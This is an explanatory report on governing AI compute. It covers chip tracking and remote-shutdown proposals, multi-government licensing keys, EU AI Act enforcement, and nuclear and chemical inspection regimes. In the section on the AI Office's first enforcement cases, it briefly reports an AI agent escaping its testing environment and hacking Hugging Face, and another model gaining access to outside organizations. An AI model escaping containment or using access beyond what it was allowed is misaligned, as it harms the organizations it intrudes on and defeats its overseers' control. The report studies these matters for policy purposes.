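The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill that month and called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately, but never in writing, that the company could meet them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips.

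Lawmakers have attached the Act to the annual defense bill, along with the MATCH Act and a third bill on chip exports (AIAIAI.FYI, *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts*, 2026). The bill's text came out on December 8, 2026, and the House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Act is not yet law, but Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

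### Nvidia's location software

On November 30, 2026, before the vote, Nvidia said it would make its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, mandatory for "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. It had announced the tool in December 2025 as optional for customers. The software lets neoclouds prove the identity and location of their chips, and the records feed into audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software uses signal delay along with other data from the servers.

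The tool covers more than 100,000 data center chips, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. Smugglers can also choose not to install it, although chips that fail to report from a registered site would look suspicious.

If the Singaporean owner of the Malaysian cluster is a neocloud, it will have to install the software. The records would show that its 1,000 H100s are still in Malaysia, but not that a Chinese developer is renting them. A count of servers during an end-use check would not show this either.

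### The H20 dispute

China objected to such features before any law required them. On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market under US export rules. The regulator cited calls in Congress for tracking features and claims by American AI experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. It told the company to explain the risks and submit evidence.

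Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., wrote that the chips had no kill switches and should not have them, because hackers and hostile states could exploit a permanent built-in control. He distinguished such controls from optional software that works with the user's knowledge, like a feature for finding a lost phone.

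The regulator published no technical evidence of a shutdown function, and nobody has publicly demonstrated one in the H20. Beijing also had other motives, since Washington had just agreed to let H20 sales resume and China wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. But the worry had some basis, because an American bill to require tracking was already before Congress, and a later law or firmware update could add functions that a chip lacked when it was sold. Reber's distinction has also become less reassuring now that foreign neoclouds must accept Nvidia's "optional" software to keep doing business with the company.

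### Who orders the shutdown

Under the *Lotus* judgment, a state may not exercise power on another state's territory without permission. No international court has decided whether remotely disabling a chip in another state counts as doing so. The answer depends largely on who controls the disabling mechanism and for what purpose.

When a seller disables chips remotely, it is normally a matter of contract. If a customer in Malaysia stops paying and the seller shuts off the chips under terms the customer accepted, no government has acted. In 2022, after Russian troops looted a John Deere dealership in occupied Ukraine, someone remotely locked the stolen machines, some of which had reached Chechnya. Few people saw this as a violation of Russian sovereignty. The host state's law still applies to the seller. Malaysia's Computer Crimes Act makes it an offense to modify a computer's contents without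 authorization, so a shutdown the contract does not allow could expose the seller to prosecution.

The legal position changes if the seller's government orders the shutdown. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a company's conduct counts as the state's own when the company acts on the state's instructions. Malaysia could then argue that the United States, acting through Nvidia, had shut down a Malaysian data center to punish a breach of American law, which US agents could not lawfully have done in person.

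The US government could reply that it gave an order in California to a Californian company, and that declining to renew a license is no different from refusing to sell more chips. This argument is more convincing for a license that lapses than for a shutdown command, because a company that lets a license lapse is only withholding something, while a shutdown command interferes with a machine that would otherwise have kept running. The buyer may have accepted the license along with the chip, but the buyer's acceptance cannot replace the host government's consent, and a government does not clearly consent by letting such chips through customs.

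Software companies already face similar pressure. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. India had not adopted those sanctions. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services within days. A chipmaker with offices and customers in the host state could face the same kind of suit.

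A treaty could provide the missing permission. If Malaysia agreed in advance that chips on its territory would stop after a specified violation, a shutdown within those terms would respect its sovereignty. But a treaty between the United States and China could not authorize them to disable chips in Malaysia, because treaties do not bind states that have not joined them. A state that withdrew from a treaty would take back its consent, but its chips would still need foreign licenses. The treaty would have to give departing states permanent licenses, or the right to leave would be worth little.

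### The debate on sovereignty in cyberspace

States disagree about whether sovereignty is itself a binding rule in cyberspace or only a principle behind other rules, such as the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) compares their positions. The article is about foreign states stealing or corrupting AI models, but the same positions can apply to remotely disabling chips in another country.

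France and the African Union, which represents 55 states, take the strictest view. They hold that a state that accesses computer systems on another state's territory without authorization violates that state's sovereignty, even if it causes no damage. Austria's 2024 position paper extends this to industrial espionage. Japan and most Western states treat sovereignty as a legal rule but find a violation only if there is some effect, such as physical damage, a loss of function or interference with government work. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a guide by legal experts convened at a NATO-accredited center in Estonia, takes the same approach.

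Britain does not accept that such a rule exists yet and relies on the ban on intervention, which generally requires coercion. The United States said in 2021 that a cyber operation could violate international law "in certain circumstances" and has avoided a clearer answer. Both governments' intelligence agencies enter foreign networks. China and Russia strongly invoke sovereignty, though other governments often accuse them of violating it.

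A foreign government that secretly made chips report their location would violate sovereignty on the French view but probably not on the Japanese one, because the chips would still work. A government-ordered shutdown without consent would probably violate it on both views because of the loss of function. On the British view, the shutdown's purpose would matter, specifically whether it was meant to force the host government to change a policy. Disabling every AI chip in Malaysia to make its government drop a trade agreement with China would be much easier to call coercion than disabling one cluster over an unlicensed lease.

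Kurosaki argues that customary law is moving toward the strict view, partly because states now regard AI infrastructure as vital and want it protected. He notes that China and Russia deny accusations of intrusion instead of claiming a right to intrude, which leaves the rule intact. But it is too early to say that the strict view has won, because custom also requires practice from the states most affected, and two of the most capable cyber powers have not accepted that view.

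Whether a general rule of sovereignty applies in cyberspace may matter less for shutdowns than the debate suggests, because an older, separate rule bars states from enforcing their laws abroad. The *Tallinn Manual* applies that rule to cyberspace too. Britain could reject a general rule of cyber sovereignty and still object if American officials disabled a data center in London to enforce an export license.

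### Keys held by several governments

A government that alone controlled a remote off-switch would have great power over countries that import chips, so some designers want to divide the control. The best-known proposal is "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEG, which James Petrie and colleagues described in papers in 2025. A secure processor would sit beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, monitor its instructions and data, and enforce agreed rules. If someone opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

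Ansari describes one version in which the chip would need a license approved by all or a majority of a chosen group of governments. The designers doubted that chips could check compliance fully automatically, partly because governments would see this as a violation of their sovereignty. Scher and Thiergart estimated that engineers could design and test one form of FlexHEG in under two years and add it to existing chips, though strong physical security could take longer. Ansari rates control by several governments as speculative and reports that no prototype exists.

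The number of required signatures determines who can disable the chips. If *k* of *n* governments must sign each renewal, any *n* − *k* + 1 of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign.

| Signatures needed | Who can stop the chips | If one government loses its key |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | Either government | All the chips stop |
| 2 of 3 | Any two | Both of the others must sign |
| 3 of 5 | Any three | Three of the other four must sign |
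| 5 of 5 | Any one | All the chips stop |

Requiring every member's signature would let any member shut down the others' chips by refusing to sign, so it protects sovereignty less than it may seem to. An agreement between only the United States and China would have to require either one signature or both. If both had to sign, either country could shut down the other's chips, and if one signature were enough, each could license whatever it liked.

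Adding the host state as a third key holder and requiring two signatures would stop any government from acting alone. Malaysia could keep its data centers running with the support of either the United States or China. Those two could also outvote Malaysia, so it would have to consent to that possibility when it joined. The arrangement would reduce the *Lotus* problem, but the political problem would remain.

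Shared control also creates new disputes. Governments could withhold signatures to win concessions on tariffs or an unrelated war. After a coup, rival authorities might claim the same key. Backup copies would protect against loss but make theft easier, and someone who stole enough keys could license forbidden training runs.

Designers could instead let chips run unless a majority voted to stop them. A deadlock or lost key would then not harm ordinary users, but an operator could block the stop command by disconnecting the chips. Licenses that expire avoid this weakness, but they would stop lawful work whenever governments failed to agree.

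A longer license gives governments more time to settle a dispute but also lets a violator keep computing for longer. With monthly renewals, a cluster of 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed could perform about 10^26 operations before its last license ran out.

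## How the European Union divides enforcement with its member states

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already enforces a compute threshold across the member states, while control of AI chips by several governments is still only a proposal. Under the AI Act of 2024, the Commission supervises the developers of the largest AI models and can fine them without asking any national government. It needs national police and courts for anything that requires force, and it has no authority over national security.

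### The 10^25 threshold

The AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, and stricter ones for those that pose a "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes that the stricter rules apply to a model if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The count is cumulative, so it includes later fine-tuning and any computation used to generate synthetic training data.

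The 1,000 H100s in Malaysia would need almost ten months to reach the threshold at 40 percent of peak speed. They would need only about 117 days if every chip ran at full peak speed throughout, as 16 H100s would have to do to reach 10^24 FLOP in two years. The cluster has 62.5 times as many chips, and the threshold is ten times as high (730 days × 10 ÷ 62.5 ≈ 117).

Passing the threshold is legal and requires no permit. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing it, or of learning that it will, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*. If the developer doesn't, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk. According to a guide by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, a developer whose model is in this category must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and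 keep the model secure. A developer can contest the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model's capabilities pose none despite the computation used, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains.

The Commission can change the threshold as technology advances. Either the European Parliament or the Council, where national ministers sit, can block a change, but no single government can.

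Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended law, shows that the AI Act applies to any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the chips are. A model trained in Germany but sold only in Malaysia is therefore generally outside the Act.

### What the Commission controls and what states keep

The Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it exercises through its AI Office, according to activeMind.legal's *Article 88*. The office can demand documents and information, and can evaluate a model through an API (a software connection) or by examining its source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. The Commission can also ask a developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of a model, withdraw it or recall it, under the European Commission's *Article 93*. Developers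 that refuse face fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, but developers of models released before then have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026.

The AI Office has to rely mainly on a developer's own records to learn how much computation a training run used, because its powers over models do not allow officials to enter a building.

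National authorities keep most of the supervision of AI systems, the Act's term for finished products such as a program that screens job applicants. They can ask the Commission to use its powers over the underlying model, but they can't use those powers themselves. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing by the European Parliament's researchers, calls this division of enforcement a hybrid model. National enforcement started slowly. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

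The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, shifted some enforcement power from member states to the EU on July 27, 2026. It did not change the powers over models, but it gave the AI Office sole charge of many systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer or another company in the same group also made the model. The AI Office also supervises AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

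| Subject | Supervisor | Who may enter premises in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| A general-purpose model | Commission | The model rules give no such power |
| A developer's own product built on its model | AI Office, except in areas such as policing, courts and critical infrastructure | AI Office officials, with national help |
| Most other AI products | National authorities | National inspectors |
| Systems solely for defense or national security | The member state | Whoever national law allows |

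The AI Office can now, for the products it supervises, enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff. It must inform the national authority first. If the company obstructs the inspection, the national authority must help, calling in the police where appropriate. Some countries require a judge's approval for entry. The judge may check that the planned coercion is neither arbitrary nor excessive, but may not decide whether the inspection is necessary or demand the AI Office's case file. Only the EU's Court of Justice can review whether the AI Office's decision was lawful.

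EU competition officials have carried out surprise inspections on similar terms for decades, and Euratom's inspectors visit nuclear sites in member states. The new power is less well suited to data centers because it covers premises "of the operator concerned", meaning the company under investigation, and many developers rent their chips. If a cloud company with no other role in the product owns the building, AI Office officials probably could not enter. They could ask the national authority to inspect it for them, using whatever powers national law provides.

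### The first enforcement cases

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to hold "technical compliance dialogues" with developers first and to use formal powers if these are not enough.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received a request.

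The most important requests concern two incidents from that summer. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organizations. The AI Office had found the documents volunteered by the two companies insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier had warned in September that Brussels could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Under Article 93, the developer would have to carry out the recall or risk a fine.

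On December 6 the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, and formal investigations could open that month (Stanciuc, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026). The Commission had not announced any fines or recalls. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026), so it could probably examine only a few models closely at a time.

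Whether the Act covers these incidents is disputed. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to models that escape during testing, and Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports similar doubts among legal experts. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, but Article 55 requires developers to assess systemic risks that arise from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The Commission's case is therefore stronger for a model already on sale in Europe than for one that has never been released.

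The outcome matters for compute rules because developers train models before selling them. If the narrow reading prevails, the threshold will apply to finished models, but the Commission will have little authority over a dangerous training run while it is under way.

### When a member state invokes national security

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union provides that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The AI Act does not affect that responsibility, and it also excludes AI systems marketed or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A system that also has civilian uses remains covered.

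Suppose a French company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP near Paris. The AI Office asks for the company's risk assessment, and the French government replies that the training run was for national security.

If the company built the model only for the French army and never markets it, France is right that the Act doesn't apply, however large the training run. If the company also sells the model to businesses, the Act covers the civilian version, and the AI Office can demand its documents and test it. France can still keep a classified version for the army outside the AI Office's authority.

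The hard case arises when the company sells a model to businesses but the French government insists that the model's training is a state secret. The AI Office first decides whether to press its request. If it does, the Commission can fine the company, which can challenge the fine in the EU's General Court and, on appeal, the Court of Justice. The Commission could also sue France in the Court of Justice for obstructing EU law. In either case, EU judges decide whether the security exclusion applies.

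EU courts have not simply accepted governments' claims of national security. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), France and other governments argued that Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union put their rules on storing telephone and internet records outside EU law. The Court held that a security purpose alone does not make EU law inapplicable. It distinguished the activities of a state's own services from the state's orders to private companies, and held that EU law covered the orders. The judgment depended partly on the wording of a telecommunications directive, so it does not settle the question for AI. But it suggests that France would have a stronger case for exempting a cluster run by its army than a private company's commercial model.

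In 2008 the Court also ruled against Italy, which had bought Agusta helicopters for its police and other civilian services without competitive bidding. Italy argued that the aircraft could have military uses. The Court found that only the civilian use was certain, so the ordinary rules on public contracts applied. A company could argue that almost any large AI model is potentially useful to an army, but that argument would probably fail for the same reason.

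France could also defend itself under Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets a state withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests. The Court expects the state to justify using this exception, but judges can't easily test a claim when the evidence is secret.

The Court would also be slow. A case can take two years, while the run might take three months. Judges can order a state to stop an activity in the meantime, but they have no police to enforce the order. In 2021 the Court ordered Poland to stop mining coal at Turów, near the Czech border. When Poland refused, the Court imposed a penalty of €500,000 a day, but the mine kept operating. The Commission eventually deducted about €68 million from EU payments to Poland. A government that considered a training run vital to its security might well pay that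 much.

National courts can also resist EU law. The French government asked France's highest administrative court to disregard the judgment in *La Quadrature du Net*. The court declined in 2021 but reserved the right to set EU law aside where applying it would leave French security without the protection the constitution requires.

### Developers outside the EU

Before the Chinese developer in Malaysia can sell its model in Europe, it must appoint an authorized representative in the EU. The representative must keep the technical documents, answer the AI Office's questions and end the arrangement if it believes the developer is breaking the rules. Developers of open-source models don't need a representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

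The representative gives the AI Office a contact but few assets to collect from, because the Commission fines the developer for breaking the model rules. National courts in the EU enforce those fines against the developer's bank accounts and property there. No treaty obliges Chinese or Malaysian courts to do the same, and courts generally refuse to collect another government's penalties.

Between 2022 and 2024, data protection authorities in France, Italy, Greece and the Netherlands fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no office in the EU, a total of more than €90 million. The company denied that European law applied to it, and by late 2025 none of the four authorities had reported collecting the money.

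The Commission has more leverage over a developer that wants to keep its European customers. It can ask the developer to withdraw the model, and a developer that ignores the request will find it harder to sign contracts with European companies. If the developer also runs its own chatbot, the digital omnibus gives the AI Office the powers of a product safety authority. If the chatbot poses a serious risk and nothing else works, the AI Office can require internet companies to restrict access to the chatbot's website.

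Blocking a website does little once the developer has published the model's weights, because European users can keep running the copies they have downloaded. None of these measures stops the cluster in Malaysia, so a developer willing to give up the European market can continue training there, and the Act would then mostly not apply to it.

### Export licenses and ASML

The EU divides the work differently for export controls. A 2021 EU regulation sets common rules and a common control list for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The Commission updates the list, but national authorities decide on individual licenses, and customs officers and prosecutors in each country deal with violations. A member state can also control unlisted goods for reasons of public security.

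Export controls fall under EU law even when a member state adopts them for security reasons. In *Werner* (1995), Germany had refused to license a German company's sale of a furnace to Libya, citing its security and foreign relations. The Court of Justice held that such restrictions belong to the EU's common trade policy, but that EU rules allowed Germany to impose them. The EU therefore has authority over export controls, while member states make the sensitive decisions.

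The Netherlands used its national power to control exports of ASML's lithography machines. From September 2023, ASML needed a Dutch license to export its more advanced immersion machines outside the EU. A few months later, the government partly revoked one of these licenses, which stopped deliveries to a small number of Chinese customers. In September 2024, it extended the requirement to two older models, the 1970i and 1980i. The United States already required its own license for some shipments of those machines, and ASML now applied to the Dutch government instead.

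The Commission did not have to approve any of these decisions. This is the national discretion that the MATCH Act would put under pressure.

National licensing could let companies apply to the most lenient government, so the regulation has safeguards. An exporter based in the EU must normally apply in the country where it is established, so ASML can't avoid a Dutch refusal by shipping a machine through Hamburg. If one country refuses a license, another must consult it before approving essentially the same sale within the next three years. The second country can still approve the sale, but it must explain its decision to the other member states and the Commission.

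## How nuclear and chemical treaties share enforcement with states

Under the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, national governments do most of the enforcement against people and companies. International inspectors check whether each government meets its obligations, and political bodies made up of other governments decide what to do if it doesn't. The European Commission, by contrast, can fine an AI developer directly because EU members gave it that power.

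The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

| Step | Nuclear safeguards | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Make rules for companies and punish offenders | The state | The state |
| Declare materials and sites | The state | The state |
| Inspect declared sites | IAEA | OPCW |
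| Demand access to a suspicious site | IAEA | Any other party to the treaty |
| Decide whether the state has broken its promises | IAEA Board of Governors (35 states) | OPCW Executive Council (41 states) and conference of all parties |
| Punish the state | Mainly the UN Security Council | The conference, and in grave cases the Security Council |

### Nuclear accounts

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. The five states the treaty recognizes as nuclear powers have no such duty, though all of them accept some inspections voluntarily.

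Most states' safeguards agreements with the IAEA follow INFCIRC/153, a model from the early 1970s in which the agency set out what each side must do. Each agreement covers all nuclear material in peaceful activities on the state's territory, under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere.

The first step falls to the state, which must run a national accounting system that divides nuclear sites into "material balance areas", zones small enough for operators to measure everything that enters and leaves. Operators keep the records, and the government reports each month's inventory changes to the IAEA within 30 days of the month's end. Operators also periodically measure their actual stock. If the records show 500 kilograms and the measurement finds 499.2, 0.8 kilograms are "unaccounted for", and inspectors must judge whether measurement error could explain the difference.

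The agency audits these accounts instead of keeping its own. INFCIRC/153 requires it to make full use of the state's system and avoid duplicating it, but also to take independent measurements.

A state can withdraw nuclear material from inspection to use it for military purposes other than explosives, such as submarine fuel. It must tell the IAEA how much it is withdrawing and agree with the agency on when inspections resume, but the agency has no right to classified details. Brazil and Australia, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, have been negotiating such arrangements. A similar clause in a compute treaty would be a much bigger loophole, because an army can use the same chips as a commercial developer.

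### What inspectors may see

On a routine inspection, IAEA inspectors may examine the records but may visit only the "strategic points" that the state and the agency have agreed on. The agency must give 24 hours' notice for larger sites that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent, and a week's notice for most others, although it may make some routine visits unannounced. The state can reject individual inspectors and send officials to accompany the rest. Inspectors may not operate equipment or direct the staff, so they must ask the operator if they want something done, such as opening a valve.

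The model agreement also limits how much the agency may inspect. For a typical power reactor, the maximum is 50 person-days a year. For a large plant that handles plutonium, it is 30 × √*E* person-days or 450, whichever is greater, where *E* is the larger of the plant's stock and annual throughput in kilograms. The maximum is therefore 900 person-days a year for a plant with 900 kilograms, and only 1,800 for a plant with four times as much.

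These rules work best for material that the state has declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program despite its safeguards agreement, and had done some of the work at a site that the IAEA visited regularly. According to the IAEA, that discovery and later events in North Korea showed that the agency also had to look for undeclared material. In May 1997, its Board approved a model Additional Protocol, which states can choose to add to their agreements, and more than 140 have done so.

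An Additional Protocol to a state's IAEA safeguards agreement requires the state to declare more, such as its uranium mines and centrifuge manufacturing, and gives inspectors access to more places. According to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice before visiting a location the state has not declared, but only two hours' notice for certain visits at declared nuclear sites.

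The IAEA sends its notice to the government even if a private company owns the site. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the same agency that licenses AI chips, then has to notify the owner or operator in writing as soon as possible. The IAEA has no direct authority over the company. If the company refuses access, the government has to secure it under its own law.

The agency can also use an older tool, the special inspection, if it considers the state's information inadequate. Under INFCIRC/153, inspectors can then visit additional locations, but only "in agreement with the State". If the state refuses, the Board can declare that access is essential and urgent and call on the state to grant it without delay. This makes the refusal a more serious violation, but inspectors still can't enter.

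### North Korea's refusal

The IAEA has used special inspections only twice, in Romania and North Korea. Romania's new government invited the inspection there in 1992 to investigate what the Ceaușescu regime had done.

North Korea's safeguards agreement took effect in April 1992. In its initial declaration, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. IAEA laboratories analyzed samples from the Yongbyon site and found signs that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it probably had more than it admitted. American satellite images also showed two buildings there that seemed to hold nuclear waste, and that waste could have revealed how much plutonium North Korea had separated.

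On February 9, 1993, the agency requested a special inspection of the two buildings. North Korea replied that they were military sites unrelated to its nuclear program. The Board backed the request later that month, and on March 12 North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, which permits withdrawal on three months' notice. On April 1 the Board found North Korea in non-compliance and reported it to the Security Council. In May the Council passed a resolution, with China abstaining, that called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions.

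The inspectors found within months that North Korea's declaration was false. But every later step depended on governments, and none was prepared to force the buildings open. The United States negotiated instead. North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty a day before it was to take effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That agreement collapsed in 2002. North Korea left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006, after which the Security Council imposed sanctions.

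### Iran after the Board's finding

On June 12, 2025, the IAEA's Board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement, according to a Reuters story on MyJoyOnline. The resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), states that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material. Inspectors had found uranium particles at undeclared sites, and the agency concluded that Iran had not declared material and activities at three of them, Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad.

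The IAEA's Statute requires the Board to report non-compliance to the Security Council, but the Board delayed reporting Iran to give it time to cooperate.

Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the same day. Inspectors planned to visit it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The United States joined the attack nine days later. The Board's resolution did not authorize force, and the Board has no power to do so. Israel had prepared the operation for months, so the vote probably did not cause it, though Iran accused the agency of providing a pretext.

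Iran then passed a law that suspended cooperation with the IAEA until its Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met (IAEA, 2025). Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach of a treaty, and the IAEA Board later stressed that Iran could not suspend the agreement unilaterally. But the people who control access to Iranian nuclear sites answer to the Iranian government, and they followed Iranian law.

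UN sanctions on Iran returned through a separate procedure under the 2015 nuclear deal. A participant could complain that Iran was seriously breaking its commitments, and the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Because any permanent member could veto continued relief, Russia and China lost their usual power to veto sanctions. France, Germany and Britain started the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on September 27, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

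That month Iran and the IAEA agreed on a process for resuming inspections at the bombed sites. Iran canceled the agreement in November, after the Board passed another resolution urging it to cooperate (Davenport, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, 2025). A new war with the United States and Israel began on February 28, 2026, and nuclear sites were among the targets (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

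France, Germany, Britain and the United States acknowledge in a joint statement, the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), that the Board repeatedly postponed its report to the Security Council. In a June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board noted that inspectors had been unable to verify Iran's declared uranium for a year. On September 9, almost fifteen months after the original finding, it voted to send the report, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions.

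After a similar report in 2006, the Security Council imposed several rounds of sanctions on Iran. New measures are unlikely this time because Russia and China opposed the report and can veto them, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). On September 17, the two countries vetoed an American proposal to extend the mandate of a panel of experts meant to monitor the restored sanctions. The panel had never started work because the Council had not approved its members. *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (Kossaify, 2026) reports that China and Russia have also blocked the Council's sanctions committee. The sanctions formally remain in force, but Russia calls their return illegal, and each government largely decides how strictly to apply them.

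In November 2026 the IAEA told its Board that inspectors had visited only one Iranian site in the previous quarter, the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Four Western governments said that no technical obstacle prevented visits to the bombed sites (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed*, 2026). Iran says that talks on monitoring cannot proceed while it faces military threats (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is*, 2026). The agency still does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is.

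Nuclear accounting gave other governments precise information about Iran's uranium for as long as Iran allowed inspections. Before the 2025 strikes, the IAEA knew that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60 percent, close to weapons grade. It has been unable to verify what happened to that uranium since. Bombing can destroy centrifuges, but it also gives the attacked state a reason, or at least an excuse, to keep inspectors out.

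### Euratom and the Argentine–Brazilian agency

Some states have a regional inspectorate as well as the IAEA. The oldest is Euratom, the European nuclear community founded in 1957, whose inspectors work for the European Commission. The Commission can punish companies directly, a power usually left to states. In 1990 it placed a German fuel manufacturer, ANF Lingen, under outside administration for four months after the company shipped enriched uranium to the United States without declaring it. The Court of Justice upheld the decision.

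Most Euratom members also had to accept IAEA inspections under the NPT, so two sets of inspectors had to check the same material. In 1992 the two bodies agreed on a "partnership approach" to avoid this duplication. If a task needs only one inspector, one inspector does it for both bodies. They also share cameras, measuring instruments and laboratory work. This let the IAEA substantially reduce its inspection work in the EU, though each body still reaches its own conclusion about whether material is missing.

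Argentina and Brazil created their own agency, ABACC, in 1991. Both countries had run secret nuclear programs under military governments, and neither had yet joined the NPT. ABACC has a small permanent staff in Rio de Janeiro and borrows most of its inspectors from the two countries' nuclear authorities. Each country's inspectors check the other's sites. The IAEA also inspects both countries under a four-party agreement with them and ABACC.

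Rivals have a strong motive to inspect each other carefully, and each government knows it will have to accept at home whatever it demands of the other. But neither Argentina nor Brazil has adopted the Additional Protocol, and both still guard their technology. In 2004 Brazil put up screens to hide the centrifuges at its Resende enrichment plant from the IAEA. After months of argument, the agency accepted a compromise that let inspectors check the pipes and valves around the centrifuges but not see the centrifuges themselves. Inspectors could still measure how much uranium went in and came out, which was the information they needed.

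### National laws against chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans an entire class of weapons for all its 193 parties, with no privileged group of states. It depends heavily on national implementation, which means that each state must pass and enforce laws to make people under its jurisdiction obey the treaty. Under Article VII, a party must make it a crime for anyone on its territory to develop, make or use chemical weapons, and for its own nationals to do so anywhere in the world. *Information About the Convention*, published by India's National Authority (NACWC), explains that each party must also set up a National Authority to deal with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW).

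Japan's experience before it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention shows why such laws matter. Japan had no law that specifically banned making the nerve agent sarin when the cult Aum Shinrikyo released it in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than a dozen people on the subway alone. Parliament passed such a law within weeks of the second attack. An international inspectorate would have been of little use against the cult, because stopping it required police with search warrants.

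Dozens of parties still lack laws that cover all the main requirements. The OPCW can offer them model laws and legal advice, but it can't legislate for them or prosecute anyone.

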